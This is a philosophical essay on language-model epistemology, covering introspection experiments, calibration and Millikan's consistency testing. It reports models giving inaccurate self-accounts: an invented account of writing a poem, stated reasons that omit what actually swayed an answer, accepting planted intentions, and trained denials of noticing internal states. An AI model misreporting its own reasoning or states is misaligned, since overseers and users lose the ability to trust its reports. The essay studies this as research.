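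Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that no test of behaviour could settle the matter, because following a rule differs from conforming to it. A speaker who follows a rule of inference treats it as binding and accepts correction under it. According to Sambrotta, training teaches a model only which words tend to go together, so its outputs simulate assertions. Sambrotta considers whether a chatbot might instead assert things on someone's behalf, as a spokesperson does, but objects that it is usually unclear who that would be. A chatbot's remarks might also be halfway to assertions, like a young child's, but Sambrotta denies that it has even a partial grasp of the norms of inference. Sambrotta is more sympathetic to the view that people who talk to chatbots are engaging in a kind of make-believe, which would explain why the outputs seem so much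 like assertions.

This argument is weakest where it infers what a model learned from how it learned. Millière and Buckner's warning about the redescription fallacy applies to that inference. Xin's larger models also carried each written step through to its consequences, which involves more than words that often occur together.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion by an argument that does not depend on how capable a model is. Fenoglio argues that undertaking a commitment means holding a position among people who assess one another. Others can challenge a speaker's claims, impose sanctions and stop treating the speaker as entitled, and the speaker bears the consequences. Because this position is not a skill, a model could not acquire it by performing better, and no benchmark could detect it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give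 an artificial system such a position.

Current chatbots do seem to lack it. A chatbot that withdraws a claim in one conversation may repeat it in the next, because talking to users does not normally change the model's weights. Engineers can partly fix this by giving the system a memory. But if its mistakes cause harm, the users and the developer still face the consequences.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, take a more favourable view. They argue that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models well, since it explains meaning through inference and does not start from reference to things in the world. They suggest that norms enter through training on human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give the better answer a higher score by minimising

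L = −E[ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))].

Here r is the score, x is the prompt, y_w is the answer people preferred and y_l is the other answer. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all comparisons. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly.

This makes human approval and disapproval part of how a model learns, but a human verdict enters the formula only as a preference for one answer over another. The formula has no term for the person's reason, and the model cannot dispute the verdict, whereas Brandom's participants can always ask for a reason. Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models. A realist has to reject that theory, because everyone might agree that hedgehogs are monotremes and still be wrong.

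If Fenoglio is right, current models cannot have warrant of Brandom's social kind, but they might still have reasons. A zoologist stranded alone on an island could have good reasons for calling an animal a monotreme, although nobody is there to challenge or sanction her. Fenoglio might reply that the zoologist learned to judge in a community that did both. She did, but she brought with her an ability to respond to evidence, and researchers can test a model for that ability.

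### Reasons held by a group

Few people could justify most of what they know, so perhaps it is enough if the reasons exist somewhere in the group. Hila defends a view of this kind. Commuters cross a bridge without understanding structural engineering, and engineers rely on equations they may not have proved. Hila thinks such a system can justify what its members believe if some people in each field understand the reasons for themselves, as a mathematician understands the proof that transfinite numbers exist, and if reliable processes carry the results to everyone else. Because people and processes both make mistakes, everyone also has a duty to reason carefully in their own field and to keep assessing the sources they rely on in others.

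Hila classes language models among the processes that carry results. A model can reliably pass on what people have already reasoned out, but it has no access to the reasons that make the information well founded. Hila grants that models can find new patterns and suggest hypotheses, but holds that these become knowledge only when people have explained and validated them. This requirement seems right for claims about echidnas, which people validate by looking at the animals, but too strict for claims that a system can check for itself, such as that a large number is prime. Hila worries mainly that if people leave their reasoning to models because the answers are usually right, fewer of them will understand the reasons on which the whole arrangement depends.

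Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, would assess the whole practice of using a model, by asking which task people have handed over to it and who verifies the result. They object to looking for the reasons inside the model at all. They accept the warning from Quattrociocchi and colleagues that fluent outputs give people a feeling of knowledge without the work that would justify it, but think it rests on an unfair comparison between a person supported by instruments, archives, colleagues and institutions and a model without them. People on their own also misread evidence and rationalise what they already wanted to believe, and written records, replication and hostile reviewers make up for much of this. Tools that cannot perceive or remember, such as telescopes and databases, still contribute to knowledge when people control the inputs, check the outputs and take responsibility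 for how they use them.

They concede to the internalist that present models are not knowers comparable to people, and that a model's answer has not gone through observation, criticism of sources or verification within the model. They also accept that understanding and responsibility remain with the people and institutions around the model, and that using technology within a practice does not by itself turn an assertion into knowledge.

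On their view, much depends on whether anyone in the practice can still give the reasons. If a museum uses a model to label its specimens and a curator examines the doubtful ones, the word "monotreme" on a drawer may have all the warrant Sellars wanted, because the curator can explain it. If the museum dismisses the curator and keeps the model, the labels might stay accurate for years, but nobody would be left to justify them.

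## What a system's reports about its own concepts are worth

After the curator has gone, a visitor who doubts the label on a drawer can still ask the model that wrote it. The model might reply that it is using the concept MONOTREME, that it is sure this animal is a monotreme, or that its concept MONOTREME picks out a real kind of animal. These replies sound alike, but different facts make them true, and a system would need a different kind of access to know each one.

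### Using a concept, being sure, and having a good concept

"I am using the concept MONOTREME" is a claim about what produced a judgement. It is true if the system's concept of a monotreme produced the label, and false if, say, the word "Australia" did. To determine which, the system needs access to its own processing at the time. Even that access would not fully settle the question, because what a state is about depends partly on how the system learned it and how people use the word. A system whose concept was actually MONOTREME-OR-HEDGEHOG would still call it "monotreme", and examining its own processing might not reveal the error.

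"I am sure that this is a monotreme" is a claim about the strength of the system's judgement. Taken as a description, it is true if the system is confident, whatever the animal is. But visitors usually want to know how likely the label is to be right. To provide that, the system needs access to its own confidence, and that confidence must correlate with accuracy on questions of this kind.

A system that reports "My concept MONOTREME picks out a real kind" is making a claim about animals, and nothing inside the system could make that claim true. A chemist in 1770 could have reported correctly that he was using the concept PHLOGISTON and was sure metals contained it, but examining his own mind could not have shown him that there was no such substance. To justify a claim that its concept picks out a real kind, a system needs access to the world or to people who have studied it.

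Suppose a system with perfect access to its own processing mistakes a hedgehog for a monotreme and reports that it is applying MONOTREME because the animal has spines. The report is true, but the hedgehog is still not a monotreme. A perfect report would be most useful when it gave people reason to distrust the judgement. If the Australia model could report that it had called the echidna a monotreme because the description mentioned Australia, its engineers would know not to trust its judgements about wombats, which live in Australia but are not monotremes.

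### What makes a report introspective

Language models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so they can produce such descriptions without examining their own internal states. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. They conclude that the model was imitating what people say about writing.

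A system's report about itself can be accurate because of training rather than introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so. It would say the same even if its design were different. To count as introspection, a report should be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.

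Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, adds that this influence must not pass through the model's own earlier output, since anyone could read that. He also requires the model to register its state before reporting it. If researchers stimulated a model so that it tended to say "love" and then asked what it was thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because the stimulation had made that word the most likely. Lindsey does not test for this registration directly, but he designed his questions so that a tendency to say a certain word would not be enough to answer them.

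Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) set a stricter condition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but the report fails the condition because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer.

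Comșa and Shanahan defend a weaker standard, on which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. They point out that, on some theories, people also learn about their own minds by interpreting their behaviour, much as they interpret other people's. Their example is a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model cannot read the setting directly, but it can reread the text that the setting affects. At a low temperature, Gemini Pro 1.0 correctly estimated that its temperature was low because its recent answers had been consistent and unsurprising. At a high temperature, it did not answer the same question accurately.

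Song and colleagues tested this case with four newer models from OpenAI and Google. They asked each model to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence in no particular style about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). They then asked the model whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. In a second test, the models judged their own temperature no better than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and neither kind of judgment was better than chance.

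The weaker standard seems enough if we only want to know whether a report carries information about the system. A report can be useful even if an observer could have worked out the same thing. The stricter standard matters when we want to learn something from the report that the system's visible behaviour doesn't show, such as which concept the system used to produce a correct label.

### Predicting one's own answers

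One way to test for privileged access is to see whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of their answer to a given prompt. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) explain in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models did, even when those models had been trained on the same facts about it.

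The ability was narrow. For some properties, mostly of longer answers, the models predicted their own behaviour no better than by guessing the most common behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by briefly simulating its answer, which would be harder for a long one. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would influence their answers. This gap is serious here because a museum would want to know about this kind of influence on a label.

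Song, Mahowald and Hu doubted that the comparison between models was fair. Two models with different training may differ in many ways, so one may predict the other badly even if neither has private access to itself. They therefore compared 21 open models, some nearly identical, such as two versions of the same model trained from different random seeds.

They chose grammar because a model's tendencies there can be measured directly. For two sentences that differ in one feature, S₁ and S₂, the model's preference is

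ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability it gives to the sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and calculated a second score, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model can introspect, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches that of a very similar model.

On 294 pairs of sentences that divided the models, a model's answers to questions about grammar matched the preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but matched its own preferences no better than similarity alone would predict. A second experiment on predicting words gave the same result. Within a model, answers and preferences each usually identified the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

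The comparison with near twins is demanding, because if two models have almost the same preferences, even a report that one model's preferences really caused will fit the other nearly as well. The weak agreement within each model is therefore more informative. A model may produce grammatical sentences using one body of knowledge and answer questions about grammar using another, just as it may apply MONOTREME well but describe that use badly.

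More recent work is more favourable to introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) presents tests designed to separate self-knowledge from inference, and concludes that leading models do have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they choose what to output. It finds that this ability arises from ordinary training, without specific training in self-prediction, but does not carry over easily from one model or task to another.

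### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey changed a model's internal state himself. To find the pattern of activity for a concept such as BREAD, he asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activity, and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about.

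A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 performed best, and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. Lindsey reports that none of Anthropic's released models claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the successes.

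Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of OCEAN, the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean was calm, so the concept had influenced its words even though the model did not report detecting it. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it afterwards, the model usually called it an accident. If he had also injected the concept BREAD into the model's internal activity before that point, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. This is good evidence that such reports depend on earlier internal states. It also shows that a report can accurately reflect an internal state and still mislead, since a researcher had planted the intention the model claimed.

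In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of coherent trials but named the right concept in only 13.9 per cent. For Llama, the figures were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

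"Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both models, making up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3 per cent of Llama's. The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, and had no evident connection with the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it. On their account, a model names the right concept mainly because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept.

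Two further results support them. When the researchers put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, Qwen named the injected concept correctly up to 17.7 percentage points more often, but noticed the injection at most 11.4 points more often. Qwen also named the concept correctly far less often when the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its answer.

Qwen's reports of noticing an injection call for some caution. At many layers, it said yes about as often when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer and strength where it rarely said yes about another model, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and said yes in 16.3 per cent of trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen clearly has a habit of saying yes, but these rates were lower than in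 the main test at the same setting, so the habit doesn't fully explain its reports.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that noticing a disturbance and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms in Google's Gemma3-27B. By default, a group of internal features pushes the model to answer "no" when asked whether it notices a disturbance. Earlier features respond to a wide range of disturbances and suppress this group, which allows the model to answer "yes".

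Training largely determines how readily a model reports noticing an injection. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to notice an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there had been one. Macar and colleagues then removed a pattern of activity associated with refusing requests from the post-trained version. Its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Post-training may have taught a chatbot to deny noticing anything in itself, so such a denial is weak evidence.

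Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, studied how hard these tasks are. They gave the open model OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity while it read one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. They also trained a simple probe to identify that sentence from the model's activity just before it answered. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time.

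| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The model thus learned to report something that had long been easy to read from its activity. The probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time even before any training, when the weights were random. The model's success rate fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when Rubin and colleagues introduced the disturbance six layers later.

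The 89.6 per cent may not count as introspection by the stricter standard, since a probe, an outside method that takes little compute, did better. But the probe needed access to the model's activity and hundreds of labelled examples, which one could reasonably call special knowledge. Rubin and colleagues conclude more modestly that a model can succeed at this task without any broad ability to inspect its own computation.

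### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because studies ask models to report different things. A strong artificial disturbance leaves traces throughout later processing, but a slight preference for one sentence over another may leave none that the model can use when it answers a question. The form of the question also matters, because a tendency to answer yes ruins a yes-or-no test but doesn't affect a choice among several sentences. Macar and colleagues found that models without post-training could not distinguish disturbed from undisturbed trials when asked a yes-or-no question, while the base model in Rubin and colleagues' experiment could usually identify which of nine sentences was affected.

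The studies also used different standards for success. Binder and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways, while Song, Mahowald and Hu compared nearly identical models. Lindsey made no comparison with an outside observer. Only some of the models had special training in reporting on themselves.

No experiment described here asks a model which concept it used in an ordinary judgement, and the injection results are less encouraging on this point than they first appear. A model has to identify the content of its state to report that it is using MONOTREME, and Lederman and Mahowald found that ability weak. A mechanism that detects anomalies would not help either, because it is normal for MONOTREME to be active when the question is about an echidna. MONOTREME might well be active even if the word "Australia" had produced the label instead. The tests of stated reasons come closer to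 this case, and models often left out what had changed their answers in those tests.

### Stated confidence

Confidence is easier to test, because we can compare it with how often the system is right. A system is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a confidence of c, the proportion that are correct is also c:

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

Suppose a model labels 200 specimens and gives its confidence in each label.

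| Stated confidence | Labels | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 18 points |
| 60% | 100 | 58 | 2 points |

The model is nearly calibrated at 60 per cent confidence and overconfident at 90. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.10.

Good calibration does not require much knowledge. If one animal in ten is a monotreme, a system that gives every animal a 10 per cent chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell monotremes from other animals. Calibration, like reliability, also depends on the range of cases. If the Australia model had given every "monotreme" verdict a confidence of 68 per cent, it would have been well calibrated on the first 1,000 descriptions but badly overconfident on the second 1,000, where only 10 per cent of those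 verdicts were right. The model could also have taken the 68 per cent figure from its engineers' records, without any access to its own states.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared stated confidence with accuracy in two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Without supporting evidence, GPT-4o's confidence averaged 91.5 per cent on general-knowledge questions, and it was right 94 per cent of the time. On arithmetic word problems its confidence averaged 92.4 per cent, but it was right only 24 per cent of the time. When the prompt included a correct explanation, its accuracy on these problems rose to 97 per cent and its average confidence to 99.1 per cent. Confidence was a fair guide to accuracy on two of these three tests, but a user could not have told which two from the confidence figures alone.

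Misleading evidence did more damage. When given explanations that contradicted the correct ones, GPT-3.5 solved 2.3 per cent of the arithmetic problems, and its average confidence was 93.1 per cent.

Coincidental evidence, as Kim and colleagues call it, is the most instructive case for a theory of warrant. For science questions, this meant an explanation that reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. Reading such explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67 to 85.4 per cent, while the model's average confidence hardly changed, from 85.1 to 83.5. Its calibration error therefore fell from 0.18 to 0.071. This happened because the guesses it read were right, not because it had become a better judge of its own answers. Someone who thinks confidence should follow the quality of one's reasons would not count this as an improvement.

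A model may also have a useful internal signal that never reaches its words. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model, with 318 million weights, only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. They did no post-training, so nobody had rewarded the model for admitting ignorance. To measure its internal uncertainty they used perplexity, which is higher the less probable a text is according to the model. For a text of n tokens it is

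exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(token_i | earlier tokens)).

The researchers wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented events, and 92 that added an invented detail to a real event. In one mixed prompt, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057, as he really did, and then presents the art of flying. The model's average perplexity was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented ones and 132.8 for the mixed ones. The complete real prompts appeared at most once in the training text, so the model had probably learned something about which people and events belong together, beyond memorising sentences.

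The model's wording did not reflect this. Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "I do not know" and "I have not heard" in its answers. These appeared in 8.3 per cent of answers to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5 per cent of answers to unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what a reader would expect. The model probably learned to use such phrases where the classical texts use them out of politeness. Officials in those texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. Chen and colleagues treat the reversal as only suggestive, because the figures come from seven stages of a single training run.

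They tested another four English and three Japanese models without such post-training. None expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions, although all four English models and the largest Japanese one assigned higher probability to real history than to invented history.

Counting phrases is a crude method, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of doubt because it measures how unexpected a text is, and a true sentence can be very unexpected. A model trained on European natural history from before 1800 would have given a high perplexity to the statement that some mammals lay eggs. The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most 1.56 billion weights. Still, the results show that words of doubt can come entirely from the conventions of the training text, so a model's "I'm not sure" is useful only if someone has checked that the model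 is wrong more often when it says this.

Training can narrow the gap or widen it, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence of both. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words and found it well calibrated, and moderately so on new kinds of question. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that the human ratings used in post-training favour answers without hedges. People are also an imperfect model to copy, since the psychologist Asher Koriat found that their confidence can follow how widely others share an answer more closely than whether it is true.

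### How people assess their own concepts

People also make judgements about their own concepts, not only about the things they apply them to. In *Metacognition and Abstract Concepts*, Shea (2018) argues that such judgements help determine what concepts refer to. Metacognition is having thoughts or feelings about one's own mental states. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches may realise this and be ready to accept correction from people who can. This readiness allows the person's concepts ELM and BEECH to pick out different trees even if nothing else in the person's head separates them. The same holds for more abstract concepts, such as COPYRIGHT and PATENT, which most people rely on lawyers to distinguish.

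Shea adds that people have a sense of how dependable a concept is. Psychologists rely on WORKING MEMORY without much worry but argue about REPRESSED MEMORY, and some scientists put INNATE in quotation marks to show that they don't fully endorse it. By sharing these assessments, a community gradually decides which concepts to keep. Physicists, for example, dropped ETHER and adopted SPACE-TIME.

Shea explains what such judgements do without claiming that they are especially accurate. He notes research by Kominsky and Keil suggesting that people often think they know what distinguishes two things when they would have to ask an expert. On his account, fallible judgements can still be useful. A chemist's private feeling that PHLOGISTON was a good concept was worth little, but chemists who voiced their doubts about it could prompt one another to do experiments.

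A language model can say that it would defer to a zoologist about monotremes, but whether it has the attitude Shea describes depends on what it does when corrected. Someone who defers on ELM accepts correction from people who know trees, not from just anyone. A chatbot that accepted corrections from a zoologist and a joker equally readily would be pliable rather than deferential, and its pliability would not tie its concept to what zoologists in particular know.

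A model can correctly say that MONOTREME picks out a real kind and PHLOGISTON does not. It most likely learned this from books on zoology and the history of chemistry, so the statement does not meet the conditions for introspection. This is not a defect, because introspection would not have shown whether either kind is real, and the books record observations of animals and experiments on burning metals.

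### What self-report could add to warrant

For an externalist, a judgement can have warrant even if the system reports nothing about itself, but reports could make the whole process more reliable. If the museum accepts only the labels its model gives with 90 per cent confidence, and sends the others to a zoologist, 72 per cent of the accepted labels will be right, compared with 65 per cent of all the model's labels. This works as long as confidence is higher, on the whole, when the label is right, even though the model is overconfident and whether or not its confidence comes from introspection.

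An ability to introspect could also take warrant away. If a system could detect its own reliance on the word "Australia", and would drop its verdict if it did, then failing to check would undermine its warrant under Goldman's condition about other available processes. A simple classifier avoids this problem because it has no such check available. Current models are far from having this ability, given how unreliably they name even a concept that researchers have deliberately amplified.

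Self-report seems more promising for an internalist, because it concerns what the judge can access and cite, but it can at best confirm what a judgement was based on. If a system judges that the echidna is a monotreme because echidnas lay eggs and feed their young on milk, those facts are its reasons. The report "I am using the concept MONOTREME" is not a further reason to think that the echidna is a monotreme.

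"I am sure" can be a reason only for a judge who also knows that confident answers to such questions tend to be right. Sellars required the same knowledge of John, the necktie salesman in his example. A model cannot learn this by examining its confidence more closely. It needs a record of past answers that someone has checked against the animals. A curator who has that record can use the model's confidence as a reason even if the model cannot.

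## Testing concepts by whether judgements agree

A judge can compare judgements with one another without the access to the animals that a curator needs to check a model's labels against them. Suppose a zoologist identifies a specimen as a monotreme from its skeleton, and a DNA test then gives the same answer. She has learned something about her concept as well as the specimen, because it would be surprising for two very different ways of applying MONOTREME to agree if the concept picked out nothing. If agreement of this kind supports a concept, a learned system with no independent access to the world might be able to test its concepts by comparing its own judgements.

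### Why concepts need tests of their own

Millikan has done the most to develop this idea. She holds that concepts need an epistemology of their own, prior to that of judgements. What a concept refers to lies outside the mind, so nobody can discover by reflection alone whether it refers to anything. Reflection alone could not reveal, for example, that PHLOGISTON refers to nothing. People can also make a concept adequate before they can justify any judgement that uses it, as she argued against Sellars.

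Millikan holds that knowing what one is thinking about means being able to recognise when one is thinking of it again. Inference depends on this ability. A pupil who believes that echidnas are monotremes and that monotremes lay eggs can safely conclude that echidnas lay eggs only if MONOTREME refers to the same animals both times.

Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, list three ways concepts can go wrong: emptiness, equivocation and redundancy. In redundancy, a thinker has two concepts of one thing without realising it. Millikan gives a characteristic sign for each fault.

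An empty concept can usually be applied in only a few ways. Doctors once called some people bilious, meaning that an excess of bile governed their temperament. They could apply the word by observing a person's mood, but they had no separate way to detect the excess. PHLOGISTON was also empty, yet chemists had several ways of applying it. Their trouble came from a conflict between the theory that burning released phlogiston and the finding that metals became heavier when they burned.

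An equivocal concept leads to contradictions that depend on how one applies it. In *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts* (2023), Shea imagines a fan with a concept of a musician and actor called John Baker. The songs are introspective and political, but the actor seems in public to be a bombastic, apolitical party-lover. Judgements based on the songs agree with one another, as do judgements based on the public appearances, and judgements from one source conflict only with those from the other. The fan eventually realises that the musician and the actor are two people with the same name.

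When two concepts are redundant, a learner finds that the same properties apply to both and that nothing true of one is false of the other. For example, "echidna" and "spiny anteater" are names for the same animal, but someone who has read about them in separate books may think they are different animals. As the reader learns more, they find that both have spines, eat ants, lay eggs and live in Australia.

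### Thermometers that agree

Millikan developed her account from an older theory about scientific terms. Philosophers such as Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel held that a term like "hardness" gets its meaning partly from laws that link it to other terms and partly from principles that link it to observation. Geologists accept the law that if A is harder than B and B is harder than C, then A is harder than C, and the principle that a mineral that scratches another is harder. Together these imply that if A scratches B and B scratches C, A won't be softer than C, a claim about minerals that experiments could refute. Hempel concluded that we cannot separate what "hardness" means from what we believe about hard things, and so can only test the theory as a whole. On that view, nobody could know whether a single concept was adequate until science was more or less finished.

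Millikan accepts that experience tests concepts but denies that it tests them all at once. Suppose someone puts three thermometers in a bath, one containing mercury, one containing gas, and one with a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts. All three read 40 degrees. In a cooler bath, all three read 25. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if they kept agreeing without responding to some real property of the water. The person can conclude this without knowing why mercury expands or what heat is. The only theory under test is what Millikan calls "if p then p", meaning that if the water is at 40 degrees by one method, it is at 40 degrees by the others.

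Millikan argues that how people discovered a method has no bearing on whether it works, even if they needed a theory to invent the instruments. If two thermometers disagree, at least one is faulty, and its owner might repair it by applying physics, by tinkering or by accident. Once it agrees with other thermometers, that agreement is evidence for the property, however the owner repaired it. Similarly, ancient astronomers often predicted the planets' positions accurately for good reasons that were different from the ones they gave.

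The same holds for the senses. A box that looks cubical from one side usually looks cubical from the other and feels cubical too. This agreement is not guaranteed. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and someone who looks at a rock after staring at a waterfall may see the rock as both moving and still. Our senses could disagree all the time, so it is informative that they mostly agree.

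### Why disagreement must be possible

Agreement is evidence for a concept only if the judge can recognise when judgements contradict each other, because otherwise no concept could fail the test. Millikan argues that recognising a contradiction requires perceiving something incompatible with a property, not just failing to perceive the property. Someone who picks up an apple in the dark doesn't see that it is red, but they don't see that it is not red either. To judge that it is not red, they have to see that it is green, or some other colour that excludes red. Similarly, a zoologist who has watched an animal for a month without seeing an egg has not observed that it doesn't lay eggs. She would observe this if she saw it give birth to live young.

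A thinker therefore needs negation and a grasp of contraries, which are properties that exclude one another. Papineau and Shea note that this requirement comes from concepts of properties rather than concepts of the people, kinds and stuffs that have them. The thinker must also know which properties ought to stay the same. Gold can take any shape but has one density. An echidna can be curled into a ball today and lie flat tomorrow, but if it seemed to lay eggs last year and bear live young this year, the observer must have misjudged something. Millikan thinks people learn such expectations for broad categories, such as animal species or minerals, and apply them to each new member.

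Every judgement uses at least two concepts, so no concept is tested entirely alone. "The echidna lays eggs" can be stable only if the judge can recognise both echidnas and egg-laying. But this tests only a few concepts, rather than everything the judge believes.

### A consistency tester in the mind

Millikan suggested in 1984 that people have a mental mechanism that carries out this test automatically. Shea sets out how it would work, and a pupil at a zoo can illustrate the steps:

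1. The pupil applies a concept by one means. The sign on the enclosure says "echidna", and the pupil infers that the animal inside is a monotreme.
2. The pupil applies the same concept to the same animal by another means. A keeper mentions that it gave birth to live young last week, and the pupil infers that it is not a monotreme.
3. The mechanism registers the clash. To do so, it has to recognise that the same concepts have occurred twice and that one judgement is the negation of the other.
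4. The pupil becomes less inclined to apply the concepts in those ways, and might start to distrust the signs. If a concept keeps producing contradictions, the pupil stops using it.

The pupil does not have to think about concepts. Shea suggests that the mechanism produces a feeling that something is wrong, much like the feeling of having forgotten a name. If the judgements had agreed, the concept would have stayed in use.

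A clash between judgements doesn't show which concept is at fault. Shea gives the example of a chemist who measures the boiling point of a clear liquid and infers that it is ethanol. The liquid is really methanol, but the thermometer reads too high. The chemist's concept of ethanol is involved in the resulting contradiction, although nothing is wrong with it. Since people reach so many judgements by inference, Shea thinks each test probably involves more concepts than Millikan supposed.

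Millikan also used the consistency tester to help explain what concepts are about. In her version of teleosemantics, a representation gets its content from the system that uses it. The honeybee's dance is about the location of nectar because of what the watching bees do next. But a pupil who has read about monotremes may never act on that knowledge. Millikan answers that in this case the consistency tester uses the concept. She adds that testing concepts in thought is safer than testing them in action, where a mistake could be fatal. Testing in thought also makes faults easier to find, because an action depends on many beliefs at once, and such testing can keep up with the number of concepts people acquire.

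### Two objections

According to Shea, the philosopher Robert Rupert objected in 1999 that this account is circular. To check two judgements for consistency, a mechanism must compare what they mean, but Millikan says their meaning comes partly from the same mechanism's past successes. Shea replies that we can describe the mechanism without mentioning meaning. It detects when the same mental symbols recur and when one of them carries a negation, as a clerk could find pairs of the form "Fa" and "not Fa" in a language he couldn't read. Whether this process also gives the symbols their meaning is a separate question.

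Manolo Martinez argued in 2013 that nothing determines whether such a mechanism tests for consistency or for a narrower property he called consistency*, which is agreement about states of affairs with which the thinker has some causal contact. Every test the mechanism actually runs gives the same result for both. Martinez suggested that the mechanism might instead test new concepts against older ones whose content was already fixed, and Millikan allows that action tests some concepts directly. Shea grants that the objection raises a real problem about content but denies that it counts against the mechanism's existence, because he identifies the mechanism by its operations on symbols.

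That reply is enough for a psychologist but not for a realist, who wants MONOTREME to be true or false even of the swamp animal that left no trace. No judge could apply the concept to that animal in two ways and compare the results. If agreement were all that tied the concept to the world, it would be hard to say why the concept extends to the animal. Millikan can answer that the tester kept MONOTREME because of the kind that explains the agreement, and that the swamp animal either belonged to that kind or did not. But then the kind determines whether the concept applies, and the tester at most helps us find the kind.

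### What psychologists have found

The best evidence for a mechanism of this sort comes from Koriat's research on confidence, which Shea describes. When participants answer the same question on several occasions, they are more confident of answers they give every time than of answers that vary. This holds for general knowledge, word matching, social attitudes and visual comparisons. Their confidence correlates more closely with consistency than with accuracy.

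Shea takes this as good evidence that the mind monitors whether its judgements agree. But relying on the result is risky, since someone who makes the same mistake every time will feel surer of their answer than someone who sometimes gets it right. Other studies Shea cites found that people can be surprisingly tolerant of contradictions between judgements made in different contexts. This fits Millikan's proposal, in which the mechanism compares only judgements that are active at the same time. It also means that an equivocal concept could persist for years if its two uses were never active together.

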